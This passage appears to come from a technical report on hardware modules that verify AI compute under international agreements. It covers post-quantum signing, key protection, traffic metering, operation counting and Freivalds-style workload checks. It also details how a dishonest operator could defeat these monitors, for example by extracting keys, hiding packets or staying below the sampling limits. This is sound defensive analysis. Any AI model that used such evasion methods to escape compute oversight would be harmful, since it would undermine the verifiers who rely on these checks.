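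The main replacement is ML-DSA, which NIST standardised in 2024. Most hardware papers use its earlier name, Dilithium. It comes in three sizes, ML-DSA-44, ML-DSA-65 and ML-DSA-87. ML-DSA-65, also called Dilithium-3, has a secret key of 4,032 bytes and signatures of 3,309 bytes. An American module might have to use ML-DSA-87, because El-Hadedy and Hwu (2026) note in *WEPWAWET-CORE* that the US National Security Agency requires it for national security systems and expects new acquisitions to comply from January 2027.

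Parties who don't fully trust the newer scheme can sign with both schemes. NIST accepts dual signatures if at least one of the schemes is approved and the verifier requires both signatures to be valid. A forger then has to break both schemes or steal both keys.

### How ML-DSA makes a signature

ML-DSA works with polynomials that have 256 coefficients, each a whole number modulo 8,380,417. The secret key contains two lists, s<sub>1</sub> and s<sub>2</sub>, of polynomials with small coefficients. The public key contains a short seed for a matrix A and the top 10 of the 23 bits of each coefficient of t = As<sub>1</sub> + s<sub>2</sub>. The scheme relies on the difficulty of recovering s<sub>1</sub> from A and t.

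To sign, the device goes through five steps:

1. It expands the seed into the matrix A, and a secret seed into a random mask y. Both expansions use SHAKE, a relative of SHA-3.
2. It multiplies to get w = Ay. A method similar to the Fourier transform, the number-theoretic transform, makes this fast.
3. It hashes the message together with the high-order bits of w, and turns the result into a challenge c, a polynomial whose coefficients are mostly 0 and otherwise 1 or −1.
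4. It computes the response z = y + cs<sub>1</sub>.
5. It checks that the coefficients of z and the low-order bits of w − cs<sub>2</sub> are small enough. If any is too large, it throws the attempt away and starts again with a new mask.

The rejections protect the key, because the mask y hides cs<sub>1</sub> well when the coefficients of z are in the middle of their range, but a coefficient near the edge would reveal something about s<sub>1</sub>. An accepted signature consists of z, the seed of c and a short hint. With the full t, the Verifier could calculate Az − ct, which equals w − cs<sub>2</sub> and is very close to w. The Verifier has only the top bits of t, but with the hint to make up for the missing bits, it can still recover the high-order bits of w and check the challenge.

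The number of attempts is random, so the signing time is too. In the standard, the expected average is 4.25 attempts for ML-DSA-44, 5.1 for ML-DSA-65 and 3.85 for ML-DSA-87. El-Hadedy and Hwu counted an average of 4.49 over 4,234 ML-DSA-44 signatures. About one in nine ML-DSA-65 signatures needs more than ten attempts.

### The same signer as an FPGA and as an ASIC

Two processors give results for both kinds of chip. *A Unified Cryptoprocessor for Lattice-based Signature and Key-exchange* (2022) combines Dilithium with Saber, a scheme for agreeing on encryption keys. On the FPGA, its smallest version takes 18,406 LUTs. A Dilithium-3 signature takes 46.3 microseconds of preparation, 179.3 for each attempt and 11.4 to finish, which comes to 237 microseconds if the first attempt succeeds. With the expected number of attempts, it takes four times as long:

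46.3 + 5.1 × 179.3 + 11.4 = 972 microseconds

The same group then designed KaLi, which replaces Saber with Kyber, the key-agreement scheme that NIST chose.

| | Dilithium and Saber | KaLi |
|---|---|---|
| LUTs on the FPGA | 18,406 | 23,277 |
| FPGA clock | 200 MHz | 270 MHz |
| ASIC node | 65 nm | 28 nm |
| ASIC clock | 400 MHz | 2 GHz |
| ASIC area | 0.317 mm² logic, 1.230 mm² memory | 0.263 mm² |
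| ASIC clock ÷ FPGA clock | 2.0 | 7.4 |

The ratio rises from 2.0 to 7.4 because clock speed increased more on the ASIC than on the FPGA. Both designs used the same 16 nm FPGA model, where KaLi's clock is 1.35 times as fast as the older design's. On ASICs, it is 5 times as fast. If the improved design accounts for a factor of 1.35 there too, the remaining factor of 3.7 comes from the ASIC's manufacture and clocking. KaLi's ASIC is on a newer node, and the older ASIC used a slower, low-leakage process.

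The 2 GHz figure may also overstate the speed of KaLi's logic. Aikata (2026), the lead designer of both processors, explains in the thesis *Secure and Efficient Implementations of Post-Quantum Cryptographic Algorithms* that the ASIC version runs its memory on a faster clock than its logic. If 2 GHz is the memory's clock and the logic runs at half that rate, the ratio for the logic is 3.7.

The FPGA has the newer transistors in both comparisons, so the ASIC's lead would probably be larger if both chips used the same process node. Neither ratio measures how much programmability alone slows a chip, and the general slowdown of 3.4 to 4.6 times is safer for planning.

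The area penalty for a signer should be smaller than for a hashing core, because memory takes up 80% of the 65 nm chip and FPGAs have hard memories, which are built as fixed circuits. If the FPGA needs 35 times the area for logic and 2 to 5 times for memory, it would need roughly 9 to 11 times as much silicon as the ASIC overall. FPGA designs are also still improving. *Efficient unified architecture for post-quantum cryptography* (Dobias, 2025) reports a Dilithium and Kyber design that needs half as much block memory as KaLi.

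### Choosing how often to sign

Suppose the module signed each of the 200 million frames per second separately. If every first attempt succeeded, it would need:

200 million × 237 microseconds = 47,400 cores

With retries, the number rises to about 194,000 cores and 3.6 billion LUTs, which would fill more than a thousand of the largest FPGAs considered so far. An ASIC twice as fast would still need 97,000 cores. The signatures would also take up 662 GB/s, over sixteen times the 40 GB/s of traffic they were meant to protect.

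Signing one root per second takes 0.024% of a single FPGA core's time, or 0.097% with retries. The table uses the average signing time of 972 microseconds and groups of 150 frames.

| What the module signs | Signatures per second | Cores needed | Signatures per year | Length of one proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every frame | 200 million | 194,000 | 21 exabytes | – |
| Every group hash | 1.33 million | 1,300 | 139 petabytes | – |
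| A root every 10 milliseconds | 100 | 0.097 | 10 terabytes | 448 bytes |
| A root every second | 1 | 0.00097 | 104 gigabytes | 672 bytes |
| A root every hour | 0.00028 | 0.00000027 | 29 megabytes | 1,056 bytes |

Signing records less often leaves more of them unsigned if the module loses power or someone breaks into it, but signing more often gives an attacker more signatures to study.

Signing one root a second leaves enough time for retries. Only one signature in a million needs more than 63 attempts, and 64 attempts take 11.5 milliseconds. Even the standard's limit of 814 attempts would take 146 milliseconds. The module could therefore release each signature a fixed 150 milliseconds after the batch closes, so that observers can't infer the number of attempts from the release time.

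Much slower hardware would also be fast enough. El-Hadedy and Hwu's FPGA signer needs 6.57 milliseconds on average for ML-DSA-44, six times as long as software takes on the Arm processor beside it. They built it mainly to keep the key away from that processor and the other software running on it. Bin Junaid's inexpensive microcontroller takes 157 milliseconds for a partly protected ML-DSA-65 signature. Speed is therefore no reason to prefer an ASIC for signing.

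### A signature built only from hashes

A slow signing rate also makes SLH-DSA practical. This is another NIST standard, and it uses only hash functions. The signer reveals certain secret values, which anyone can hash up through a series of Merkle trees to reach a root in the public key. The records already depend on a hash function, so using the same one in SLH-DSA adds no new mathematical assumption. ML-DSA also assumes that its lattice problem is hard, and someone could find a better way to solve it.

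Tomasi, Schöffel and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient TCitH-Based Alternatives to SLH-DSA*, compare published ASIC designs. In two designs from the same research group, both using a 22 nm process at 800 MHz, the smallest version of SLH-DSA takes 53.25 milliseconds per signature and the smallest version of ML-DSA takes 2.38, a factor of 22. Signing one root a second would keep the SLH-DSA chip busy 5% of the time. An FPGA copy with 4.6 times the delay would still finish in about a quarter of a second. SLH-DSA signatures are larger than ML-DSA's, at about 8 to 50 kilobytes depending on the version, so one per second fills between 0.25 and 1.6 terabytes a year, far less than the petabytes that batching saves.

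NIST may add to its list of standard schemes, as it is evaluating more signature schemes that do not use lattices. Tomasi and colleagues built a chip for one candidate, Mirath, that signs 17.8 times faster than the 22 nm SLH-DSA chip, but NIST had already left Mirath out of its third round. An FPGA's owner can load a new scheme later, while an ASIC's owner may have to replace the chip.

### Protecting the key from the Prover

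The module sits in the Prover's building for years and runs on the Prover's electricity. If the Prover extracts the signing key, it can sign false records.

An attacker can extract a key through power analysis, because a chip's power draw varies slightly with the data it handles. The attacker records the draw during many signatures, guesses a small part of the secret, predicts the draw for each guess and keeps the guess that fits best. In ML-DSA the obvious target is the multiplication cs<sub>1</sub>, because c is public and s<sub>1</sub> is secret. Bin Junaid cites an attack on a microcontroller that recovered a secret coefficient with 99.99% confidence from 157 recordings. An attacker could collect that many in under three minutes from a module that signs once a second. An FPGA or ASIC handles more values at once than a microcontroller, which makes the recordings noisier, so the attacker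 would probably need more of them.

The standard defence is masking. The device splits s<sub>1</sub> into two random shares that add up to it, and processes each share separately. It chooses new shares regularly, and neither share alone reveals anything about the secret. Masking doubles the work of multiplication. The size checks in step 5 are harder, because the device has to test the sum of two shares without computing it. To do this, it converts the shares into ones that combine by exclusive-OR, and then back.

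In *RISQrypt*, Tosun, Ay and colleagues measured the overhead of full masking on an FPGA. Masking increased the size of their whole system, a small processor with accelerators for Dilithium and Kyber, from 15,672 to 30,074 LUTs. The accelerators alone grew by a factor of 2.4, and the clock slowed from 61 to 60 MHz. A masked Dilithium-3 signature takes 1.23 million cycles on average, or 20.5 milliseconds, so a module that signs one root a second would spend 2% of its time signing.

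In a test of the masking, the power draw revealed the secret within 1,000 recordings when the random numbers used for masking were switched off. With them on, 100,000 recordings showed no reproducible leak. The test covered a single attempt of the signing loop, and more elaborate attacks can combine several moments of each recording. A Prover can collect 100,000 recordings in 28 hours if the module signs once a second, but needs eleven years if it signs once an hour. Signing less often therefore also helps protect the secret, provided nobody can make the module sign on demand.

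Designers can save area by masking only part of the circuit. *Partial Number Theoretic Transform Masking in Post-Quantum Cryptography (PQC) Hardware* (2026) analyses a version that masks three consecutive layers of the number-theoretic transform and takes 57% less area than masking all of them. An attacker then needs about four times as many recordings but can still recover the key. This might discourage a thief who has the device for an afternoon, but not a state that houses it for years. The results are for Kyber, and the study does not establish how well they carry over to ML-DSA.

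An attacker can also extract a key by causing errors with voltage or clock glitches. If a device signs the same message twice with the same mask y, and a fault changes the challenge in one of the runs, subtracting the two responses gives (c − c′)s<sub>1</sub>, from which the attacker can compute s<sub>1</sub>. ML-DSA's hedged mode prevents this by mixing fresh random numbers into every mask. El-Hadedy and Hwu's random number source takes only 112 LUTs on their FPGA, but they have not yet tested it across temperatures and voltages. Bin Junaid's device also verifies each signature before releasing it, which would add 128 microseconds on the Dilithium and Saber processor. In *Unified FPGA Design of Kyber and Dilithium with Provable Fault Tolerance*, Chowdhury, Mishra and colleagues (2026) build a further check into the circuit and report that it reduces performance only slightly when no faults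 occur.

Protection roughly doubles the signer's logic, a much smaller increase than the factor of about 35 in area from moving logic from an ASIC to an FPGA. An ASIC signer needs protection too. Both increases are small in absolute terms because the module needs only one signer. The masked system's 30,074 LUTs would fill 6% of a KU15P, whereas the 32 hashing cores for the same traffic fill 29%.

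A more serious weakness of the FPGA is that its circuit can be changed. El-Hadedy and Hwu's FPGA generates its own key, and the attached processor reads only zeros where the key is stored. But whoever controls that processor can load a different bitstream, and a remote Verifier has no proof that a public key came from the approved circuit. El-Hadedy and Hwu did not test their design against power analysis or faults.

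### A separate signing chip

The parties could leave hashing to the FPGA and move signing to a small fixed chip that holds the key. Ordinary secure elements, the cheap chips that guard keys in many devices, are not yet ready to do this with ML-DSA. The one in Bin Junaid's device can sign with ECDSA, but its largest storage slot holds 416 bytes, about a tenth of an ML-DSA-65 key. Bin Junaid therefore had to store the ML-DSA key in the microcontroller's ordinary memory. On an earlier board with read protection still off, Bin Junaid copied the key with a debugger and made a valid ML-DSA signature without the device. A treaty module would need a purpose-built chip, or could use a secure element for the ECDSA half of a dual signature.

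A fixed signing chip brings back the inspection problem that the FPGA was meant to reduce, but the damage it can do is limited. It receives only a 32-byte root and a few numbers, so it has no access to the traffic. It also can't alter the root unnoticed, because the Prover can recompute it. A rigged chip could still give its maker the signing key, which would let the maker forge records.

Keeping the signer separate also protects the Prover against leaks through the signatures. Anyone who knows the secret key can subtract cs<sub>1</sub> from z and read the mask y. A rigged signer could therefore hide a message of up to about three kilobytes in the mask of each ML-DSA signature, and the Prover, who does not have the key, could not detect it. A signer inside the FPGA might have access to customers' data, whereas a separate chip would have almost nothing to leak because it receives only roots.

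If the Verifier supplies the signing chip and keeps a copy of the key, it could fabricate records that incriminate the Prover. To prevent this, each party could supply its own signing chip, and a record would count only if it carried both signatures. Neither party, and neither chip's maker, could then forge a record alone. At one root per second, the extra signature adds almost no overhead. However, either party could stop the records by switching off its chip, so the agreement would have to treat a missing signature like a missing record.

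## Metering traffic and checking workloads

Metering takes very little logic, while checking workloads can take more than all the module's other jobs together. Logic usually isn't the first resource to run out in either case. A meter needs memory for its tables and a location with access to all the traffic. A workload check needs data from inside the accelerator, often faster than the module can read it.

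### Counting bytes and packets

A basic meter adds the length of every frame to a running total and reports the total at fixed intervals. On a 400 Gb/s link, a 64-bit byte counter takes more than eleven years to overflow. It needs roughly one LUT and one flip-flop per bit, so counters for bytes, packets and damaged frames in both directions take about 400 LUTs, less than a tenth of one SHA3-256 core. A time stamp is a copy of another counter that increments every clock cycle, so its resolution is 3.3 nanoseconds at 300 MHz. An ASIC would need far less area for these counters, but the saving is too small to matter.

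The module can enforce a limit with a token bucket, a counter that holds an allowance in bytes. The allowance grows at the permitted rate up to a maximum, and the module subtracts the length of every frame. If a frame is longer than the remaining allowance, the sender has exceeded the limit. With a rate of 1 Gb/s and a maximum of 125 megabytes, for example, a sender can use a full second's allowance in one burst but can't exceed 1 Gb/s for long.

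Such a limit still lets out 10.8 terabytes per day, which is enough for several large models. Adding a daily limit takes only one more counter, but that limit can't be lower than the legitimate traffic. In the worst-case format, with one token per message, 128 GPUs send about 6 terabytes of text a day. With ten tokens per message they send about 0.7 terabytes, so a daily limit could make stealing a one-terabyte model take more than a day. Metering can slow a leak, but detecting one that stays within the limit requires checking the contents of the traffic.

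### Connection tables

The module can meter total traffic on the link without a connection table, but it needs one to meter each connection separately or to rewrite packet headers, as the Active Warden does. The table for 200,000 connections takes 40 megabytes, more than four times the KU15P's roughly 9 megabytes of on-chip memory. The much bigger VP1802 has roughly 100 megabytes and could hold it.

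Putting the table in separate memory chips could require more bandwidth than three ordinary DDR4 memory banks can deliver. A 100 Gb/s link can carry 149 million short packets per second, and reading and rewriting a 200-byte entry for each one would take 60 GB/s. A better design would keep on the FPGA only the fields that every packet needs. For an ordinary IPv4 connection, these are 12 bytes of addresses and ports, 6 bytes for the replacement port and the sequence-number offset, and 16 bytes of counters. At 34 bytes per connection, the table shrinks to 6.8 megabytes, which fits on the KU15P but leaves little room for anything else.

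Whether the table of connections fits in on-chip memory depends more on the number of connections than on the choice of chip. Cankaya and colleagues expect only about a thousand connections at a time, which would need 200 kilobytes, though they cite a device that tracked 200,000. A table for six million connections would need 1.2 gigabytes, which is more than the on-chip memory of any FPGA or ASIC of this kind could hold.

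*Open Packet Processor* (Bianchi, Bonola and colleagues, 2016) describes an early FPGA switch with a table that keeps a state and four 32-bit registers for every connection and can update them with every packet. The switch ran at 156.25 MHz, accepted one packet per clock cycle and sustained 40 Gb/s. Compared with a plain switch on the same board, it used little extra logic (about 22,000 LUTs, 5% of the chip's total) but twice as many memory blocks.

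The prototype's table had about 4,000 entries. Bianchi and colleagues projected that an ASIC would run at 1 GHz, process 960 million packets per second and hold about a million entries in 32 megabytes. The projected clock is 6.4 times the prototype's 156.25 MHz, but that ratio isn't a measured gap, since nobody built the ASIC and 156.25 MHz is just the clock at which a 64-bit bus carries 10 Gb/s. Even the projected ASIC would have too little memory for the 200,000 connections in the example, since its 32 megabytes would hold only 160,000 at 200 bytes each.

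Their design also has a flaw that a dishonest Prover could exploit. Six clock cycles pass between reading an entry and writing it back, so if a second packet from the same connection arrives in between, the circuit reads the old count. Bianchi and colleagues avoid this by taking packets from more than six links in turn. A module on a single 100 Gb/s link can't do that, and at 300 MHz six cycles last 20 nanoseconds, long enough for two more of the shortest packets to arrive. The module therefore needs extra logic that passes the newest count directly to the next packet's update, or the Prover could hide traffic by sending packets back to back.

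### Counting operations across accelerators

Some agreements might limit the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. An outside observer can't easily infer this number from how long the chips ran or how much power they drew. According to Baker and colleagues, AI chips run at anywhere from less than 1% to about 90% of their peak rate, depending on the job.

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe how flexHEG devices could count the operations. Each accelerator gets a guarantee processor, a small chip that outsiders can audit. In the stronger version of the design, it has direct access to an interlock, a component on the only path by which data and instructions reach the accelerator. For operation counting, the guarantee processor has to see three things:

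- all data entering and leaving the accelerator
- which other accelerator sent each piece of data, which it can confirm through authenticated links
- how many operations its own accelerator has performed

The local count could come from the accelerator's performance counters, from the programs it receives, or from its power use. The counters are precise but come from the chip being checked. Power use is harder to fake but gives only an approximate count.

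The counting across accelerators then works as follows:

1. The operator switches each accelerator off and on again to clear its memory. Its interlock picks a new session number and sets the count for that session to zero.
2. Whenever an accelerator sends data, its interlock puts a log in front of it that lists every session that may have contributed to the data, with its count.
3. The receiving interlock adds any new sessions to its own log. For sessions it already has, it keeps the higher count.
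4. When a result leaves the cluster, the total is the sum of all the counts in its log.

A single running total would count some work twice. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs another 1,000 and returns it. With running totals, B reports 3,000 and A adds this to its own 2,000, for a total of 5,000. With a log, A has an entry of 2,000 for itself and one of 1,000 for B, which add up to the correct total of 3,000.

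Petrie and Aarne estimate that a log with a million sources takes about 30 megabytes, which they consider small next to the gigabytes that accelerators typically exchange. It is large for an FPGA, though, at three times the on-chip memory of a KU15P. Sending the log takes 0.6 milliseconds at 400 Gb/s, and merging it at one entry per clock cycle takes 3.3 milliseconds at 300 MHz. Accelerators that exchange many short messages would spend most of their time sending and merging logs. The interlocks could send only the entries that have changed, or, as Petrie and Aarne suggest, let intermediate devices summarise groups of accelerators.

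The Prover could also split one large training run into several small ones and bring the half-trained model back in as ordinary data. Petrie and Aarne propose that an auditor could examine incoming data and confirm its origin, which the interlock checks by comparing hashes. They also propose an alternative rule that data must be several months old before it can enter. If each run may use 10<sup>26</sup> operations and the delay is three months, a model that needs ten runs takes more than two years.

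The interlock's location determines what it can count. A retrofit would most likely replace the network card, so it would count only traffic between servers and would have to treat all the accelerators behind that card as one source. If direct links join 72 accelerators in a rack, the whole rack becomes one source and all its network cards have to share a log.

### Repeating the work on an FPGA

Counting operations does not show what they were for. The most direct workload check is to repeat some of the work and compare the results. Petrie and Aarne would like the guarantee processor to be able to repeat the work of one of the 192 processing units on an NVIDIA Blackwell chip, which is about 0.5% of the chip's work.

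A large current FPGA can roughly manage that. The VP1802 has about 14,000 hard multiplier blocks, and each can perform three 8-bit multiplications and three additions per clock cycle. At 500 MHz, a realistic clock for a well-designed circuit, this gives:

14,000 × 6 × 500 MHz = 42 trillion operations per second

Petrie and Aarne list NVIDIA's H100, an older accelerator, at 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so the FPGA could repeat about 2% of its work. Google's Ironwood reaches about 4,600 trillion, which lowers the share to 0.9%. These are peak rates. For 32-bit floating-point numbers, each of the FPGA's blocks performs only one multiplication and one addition per cycle, so the FPGA's total falls to 14 trillion operations per second.

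Measured speeds are lower still, at least on older FPGAs. Boutros and colleagues implemented three published designs for image-recognition networks on an Intel Arria 10 FPGA and as a 28 nm ASIC. The fastest combination of design and network reached 1.66 trillion operations per second on the FPGA when processing one image at a time. Matching one H100 would take about 1,200 of these FPGAs.

Their comparison also shows why an FPGA suits some designs for this work better than others. The area gap was similar for all three designs, averaging 8.7 times, but the speed gap depended heavily on the design, ranging from 2.8 to 6.3 times. The design with the smallest speed gap passes data along a chain of neighbouring units, so its signals travel only short distances through the FPGA's slow wiring. The design with the largest gap has wide multiplexers and many long connections.

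The area gap was larger than average in the convolution engine, which does most of the arithmetic by multiplying the image data by the network's weights. The engine took 13 to 31 times as much area on the FPGA as on the ASIC, compared with about 3 to 5 times for the memory buffers. The best design fitted 72% of its engine's logic into hard multiplier blocks, while the other two fitted about a third. Multiplying the area gap by the speed gap shows that the three engines need roughly 37, 90 and 180 times as much silicon on an FPGA for the same throughput. These figures probably understate the FPGA's disadvantage, because it had newer transistors and because Boutros and colleagues moved the FPGA designs to the ASIC unchanged. They note that a design made for an ASIC could do better.

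With a single memory bank that delivered 17 GB/s, the speed gap fell from an average factor of 4.3 to 2.0, and in one case to 1.15, because both chips spent much of their time waiting for data. A verification module would often have to wait too, since its data has to come out of an accelerator with far faster memory.

### Freivalds' check

The module doesn't have to repeat a whole calculation to check it. Most of the work in AI consists of multiplying matrices, and a method named after Rūsiņš Freivalds can test a product with much less arithmetic. Suppose the accelerator claims that C is the product of A and B, all with n rows and n columns. The checker picks a random vector r, a list of n numbers, and tests whether

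A(Br) = Cr

Multiplying an n × n matrix by a vector takes n<sup>2</sup> multiplications. The test does this three times, so it needs 3n<sup>2</sup>, while multiplying A by B in the ordinary way takes n<sup>3</sup>. At n = 8,192, the test needs about 2,700 times fewer multiplications (8,192 ÷ 3).

In a small example, A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the Prover claims 51 instead of 50. With r = (1, 1), Br is (11, 15), A(Br) is (41, 93) and Cr is (41, 94), which exposes the error. With r = (1, 0), the false entry is multiplied by zero and both sides equal (19, 43), so the check misses the error.

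A check with a random vector r of zeros and ones misses an error in the product C at most half the time. If an entry of C is wrong, the entry of r that multiplies it can be 0 or 1, and at most one of these values makes the errors in that row cancel out, whatever the rest of r contains. With k independent vectors, the chance of missing the error is at most 2<sup>−k</sup>, so twenty vectors bring it below one in a million. The checker can also draw the entries of r from a larger set. For exact arithmetic in a finite field, *Maverick* (2026) puts the chance of a miss at no more than one divided by the number of elements in the field.

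The difficulty is getting the matrices to the module. With 16-bit numbers and a 400 Gb/s link:

reading A, B and C = 3 × 8,192<sup>2</sup> × 2 bytes ÷ 50 GB/s = 8 milliseconds

multiplying A by B = 2 × 8,192<sup>3</sup> operations ÷ 10<sup>15</sup> per second = 1.1 milliseconds

The accelerator finishes seven products in the time the module takes to read one. With one random vector, 83 multipliers at 300 MHz can process the 25 billion numbers that arrive each second, so the link is the bottleneck, and it would limit an ASIC too. Checking every product would require 2.9 Tb/s, nearly twice the bandwidth of a Rubin's network cards, which the accelerator needs for its own work.

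The module can keep up more easily with larger matrices, because reading time grows with n<sup>2</sup> and multiplication time with n<sup>3</sup>. In this example, it could keep up once n reached about 60,000. But when a model serves a single user, it mostly multiplies matrices by vectors, and *Maverick* points out that checking those products takes as much work as calculating them.

If the weights stay the same, the module can avoid that problem by multiplying the weight matrix by its random vector once and keeping the result. For each later check, it needs only a few thousand multiplications and doesn't have to read the weights again. But the random vector must then stay secret for as long as the module uses it.

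A third method is to recompute a few entries of C. Each entry requires one row of A and one column of B, which together take up 32 kilobytes. The table compares the three methods for the same product, and assumes that a VP1802 with 32-bit arithmetic is used to repeat the whole multiplication.

| Method | Time per product | Products the module can check | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the whole product | 79 ms | 1 in 71 | None |
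| Freivalds' check, 20 vectors | 8 ms | 1 in 8 | Any, with a chance below one in a million |
| Recompute 299 random entries | 0.2 ms | All | Errors in few entries; 5% chance if 1% are wrong |

Freivalds' check needs 2,700 times fewer multiplications per vector than repeating the product, but here it is only about ten times faster because reading the data takes so long. Recomputing individual entries is much faster, though somewhat slower than the table suggests if the columns of B are scattered in memory. It is also good enough for many purposes, because if a Prover secretly ran a different job, almost every entry would be wrong and checking a handful would reveal it.

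All three methods work only if the module gets the real matrices. It could read them from the accelerator's memory through the server's PCIe connection, but Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated attacker might fake the replies, which pass through several other components.

### Rounding errors and predictable checks

Accelerators round their results, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers, so even a correctly computed matrix product fails an exact comparison. To allow for this, Alpay and Başaran (2026) in *Self-Verifying Measurement Records* measured the differences that correct products leave in Freivalds' check and set the tolerance at three times the largest one.

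For 16-bit products on NVIDIA Blackwell cards, the tolerance was 0.00061. A correct product left a difference of 0.00031, and flipping one bit in the result raised it to 0.0020, so the check caught the error. It also rejected a product that the card had calculated with 8-bit numbers. This helps catch a Prover who declares 16-bit work but does it faster at lower precision and uses the saved time for something else. Changes smaller than the tolerance still pass the check.

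The random vector must also be unpredictable. When Alpay and Başaran let an attacker know the vector in advance, the attacker could construct a product that was wrong by half its total size and still passed the check. They prevent this by deriving the vector from a hash of the claimed result, so any change to the result also changes the vector. A verification module could instead record the hash of the result before drawing the vector.

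Freivalds' check covers only matrix products. In language models, the attention step, which determines how much each word draws on the others, also uses a function called softmax, which turns scores into shares that add up to one. No test for softmax takes as little computation, so Alpay and Başaran recomputed the shares at higher precision. They also inserted a fault that was identical in every run. Rerunning the job on the same card did not reveal the fault, but their check showed a difference a hundred times larger than normal. A Verifier should therefore not rely on the Prover's own accelerators to confirm each other's results.

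Using different hardware brings back the rounding problem. *Kernel Contracts* (Veit, 2026) reports tests in which Wen and colleagues ran tens of thousands of model variants on several makes of chip. The models' outputs agreed with those from an NVIDIA H200 in 99.8% of cases on AMD's MI300X and in 94.9% on Huawei's Ascend 910B. A Verifier whose threshold did not allow for such differences would constantly accuse honest operators. *TAO* (2025) describes a protocol that sets a separate tolerance for each type of operation. If two parties still disagree about a result, they narrow the dispute to one operation and check only that.

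An FPGA could in principle copy an accelerator's rounding exactly, because its designers choose how every addition works. But they would first have to know how the accelerator rounds, and the copy might not fit the FPGA's hard multipliers, which would make it much larger and slower.

### How many records to check

Since the module can't check everything, the Verifier has to rely on random samples. In the example of Cankaya and colleagues, 3,200 challenges catch 0.1% misreporting 96% of the time. For a 95% chance, the Verifier needs roughly 3 ÷ p challenges, where p is the share of false records:

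| Share of false records | Challenges for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

These numbers don't depend on the size of the cluster, but a larger cluster can hide more data in the same share of records. At 40 GB/s, a cluster sends out 3,456 terabytes a day, so a Prover who smuggles out a one-terabyte model in a day has to falsify only 0.03% of the records. A Verifier who makes 3,200 challenges that day has a 60% chance of catching this, and needs about 10,400 for a 95% chance. If the Verifier spreads those 10,400 challenges over a year, the theft will almost certainly go unnoticed. Parties who worry about a single leak have to set a daily number of challenges or reduce traffic.

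The Prover can't improve these odds by spreading the stolen data thinly. One hash covers 150 frames, and a single false frame makes the whole group fail, so spreading the data thinly produces more false records than filling entire groups.

The formula also assumes that challenging a false record always exposes it. If the replay detects a false record only with probability q, for example because the tolerance is generous, p × q replaces p. At q = 50%, the Verifier needs twice as many challenges. The Prover must also not know which records the Verifier will pick until all the records are fixed.

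### Sending samples to a separate cluster

Once the module has recorded a hash, the check can happen elsewhere and much later. Cankaya and colleagues assign this check to a separate verification cluster, which repeats the computation without showing the data to the Verifier. The module then needs no arithmetic for workload checks, so the gap between FPGAs and ASICs no longer matters for them.

For text answers, this cluster can be small. On a busy link, the 150 frames behind one hash may belong to 150 different answers, and the cluster has to regenerate each answer up to the hashed frame. If this takes an average of 1,000 tokens per answer, 3,200 challenges require 480 million tokens. Three GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens per second, can generate these in about a day. The Prover has to store all the outgoing data, since any of it may be challenged. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this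 requires 1,260 petabytes a year in the worst-case format.

Training takes far more computation to repeat. If 100,000 accelerators save a copy of the model every ten minutes, a verification cluster of 1,000 needs about 17 hours to repeat one ten-minute segment. Checking thirty segments would take three weeks and would reliably catch a Prover only if about a tenth or more of all segments were false. Baker and colleagues therefore also consider checking single operations sampled by taps inside the data center. The Verifier would still have to show that these operations add up to the declared training run and nothing else, which they describe as an unsolved problem.

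The replay has to reproduce the original run closely. Cankaya and colleagues cite evidence that language models give identical output when the hardware, software and batch of requests are the same. The Prover must log these details, and the cluster should contain the same type of accelerator as the original run. The Verifier may not trust that accelerator, but could put network taps around it to stop it from communicating.

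A matching replay also does not prove that the Prover's cluster was busy with the declared job. Baker and colleagues describe how a Prover could claim to have done the same work several times, or add pointless calculations to the declared program without running them, and use the freed time for a secret project. Their remedies include looking for near-duplicate jobs and requiring the Prover to reproduce intermediate results as well as final answers.

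Even with a verification cluster, the module has to hash all the traffic at line rate, because nobody knows in advance which records the Verifier will choose. It also has to number and time-stamp the records and report any gaps. If it sits at the boundary, it must clean the packet headers and re-time the packets as well, because a message hidden in the headers or timing would reach its recipient long before any replay.

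A tap inside the data center must also sample the traffic, because the Prover can't store all of it for months. At 100 GB/s, traffic from a single tap fills a terabyte every ten seconds. If the Prover keeps only the latest terabyte, the module must record the hashes of the pieces first and then announce, within ten seconds, which ones the Prover must save. Alternatively, the module could save the samples itself, encrypted with the Prover's key. Sampling one piece in a thousand produces 100 MB/s, which fills a one-terabyte drive in just under three hours. Choosing the pieces takes only a random number and a comparison, so sampling adds storage to the module but hardly any logic.

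## Power and cost per module

A module's power has four main parts: the logic that processes packets, the transceivers, the memory chips, and the leakage that flows even when no traffic arrives. An FPGA draws more power than an ASIC mainly through its logic and leakage. Its transceivers are hard blocks, much like an ASIC's, and both kinds of module would use the same memory chips and optical parts. The power ratio of 14 that Kuon and Rose measured therefore applies to only part of the module. The size of that part depends on how much energy hashing takes.

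### Bitcoin mining and the energy of SHA-256

Bitcoin mining provides a natural experiment. Miners compete to find an input whose double SHA-256 hash is below a certain value, which they can only do by trial and error. *The Unreasonable Fundamental Incertitudes Behind Bitcoin Mining* (Courtois, Grajek and Naik, 2013) describes four generations of mining hardware: ordinary processors, graphics cards, FPGAs and, from 2013, ASICs. All four calculate the same function, and miners pay for their own electricity, so the builders had good reason to save energy.

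Dividing a machine's power by its hash rate gives the energy per hash. The table takes its hash rates and power figures from Bitcoin Wiki's *Mining hardware comparison*. One GH/s is a billion double hashes per second.

| Machine | Chip | Hash rate, GH/s | Power, W | Joules per billion hashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModMiner Quad | FPGA, 45 nm | 0.80 | 40 | 50 |
| X6500 | FPGA, 45 nm | 0.40 | 17.2 | 43 |
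| ASICMiner Sapphire | ASIC, 130 nm | 0.336 | 2.55 | 7.6 |
| Avalon, first batch | ASIC, 110 nm | 66.3 | 620 | 9.4 |
| Butterfly Labs Single SC | ASIC, 65 nm | 60 | 240 | 4.0 |
| AntMiner S1 | ASIC, 55 nm | 180 | 360 | 2.0 |

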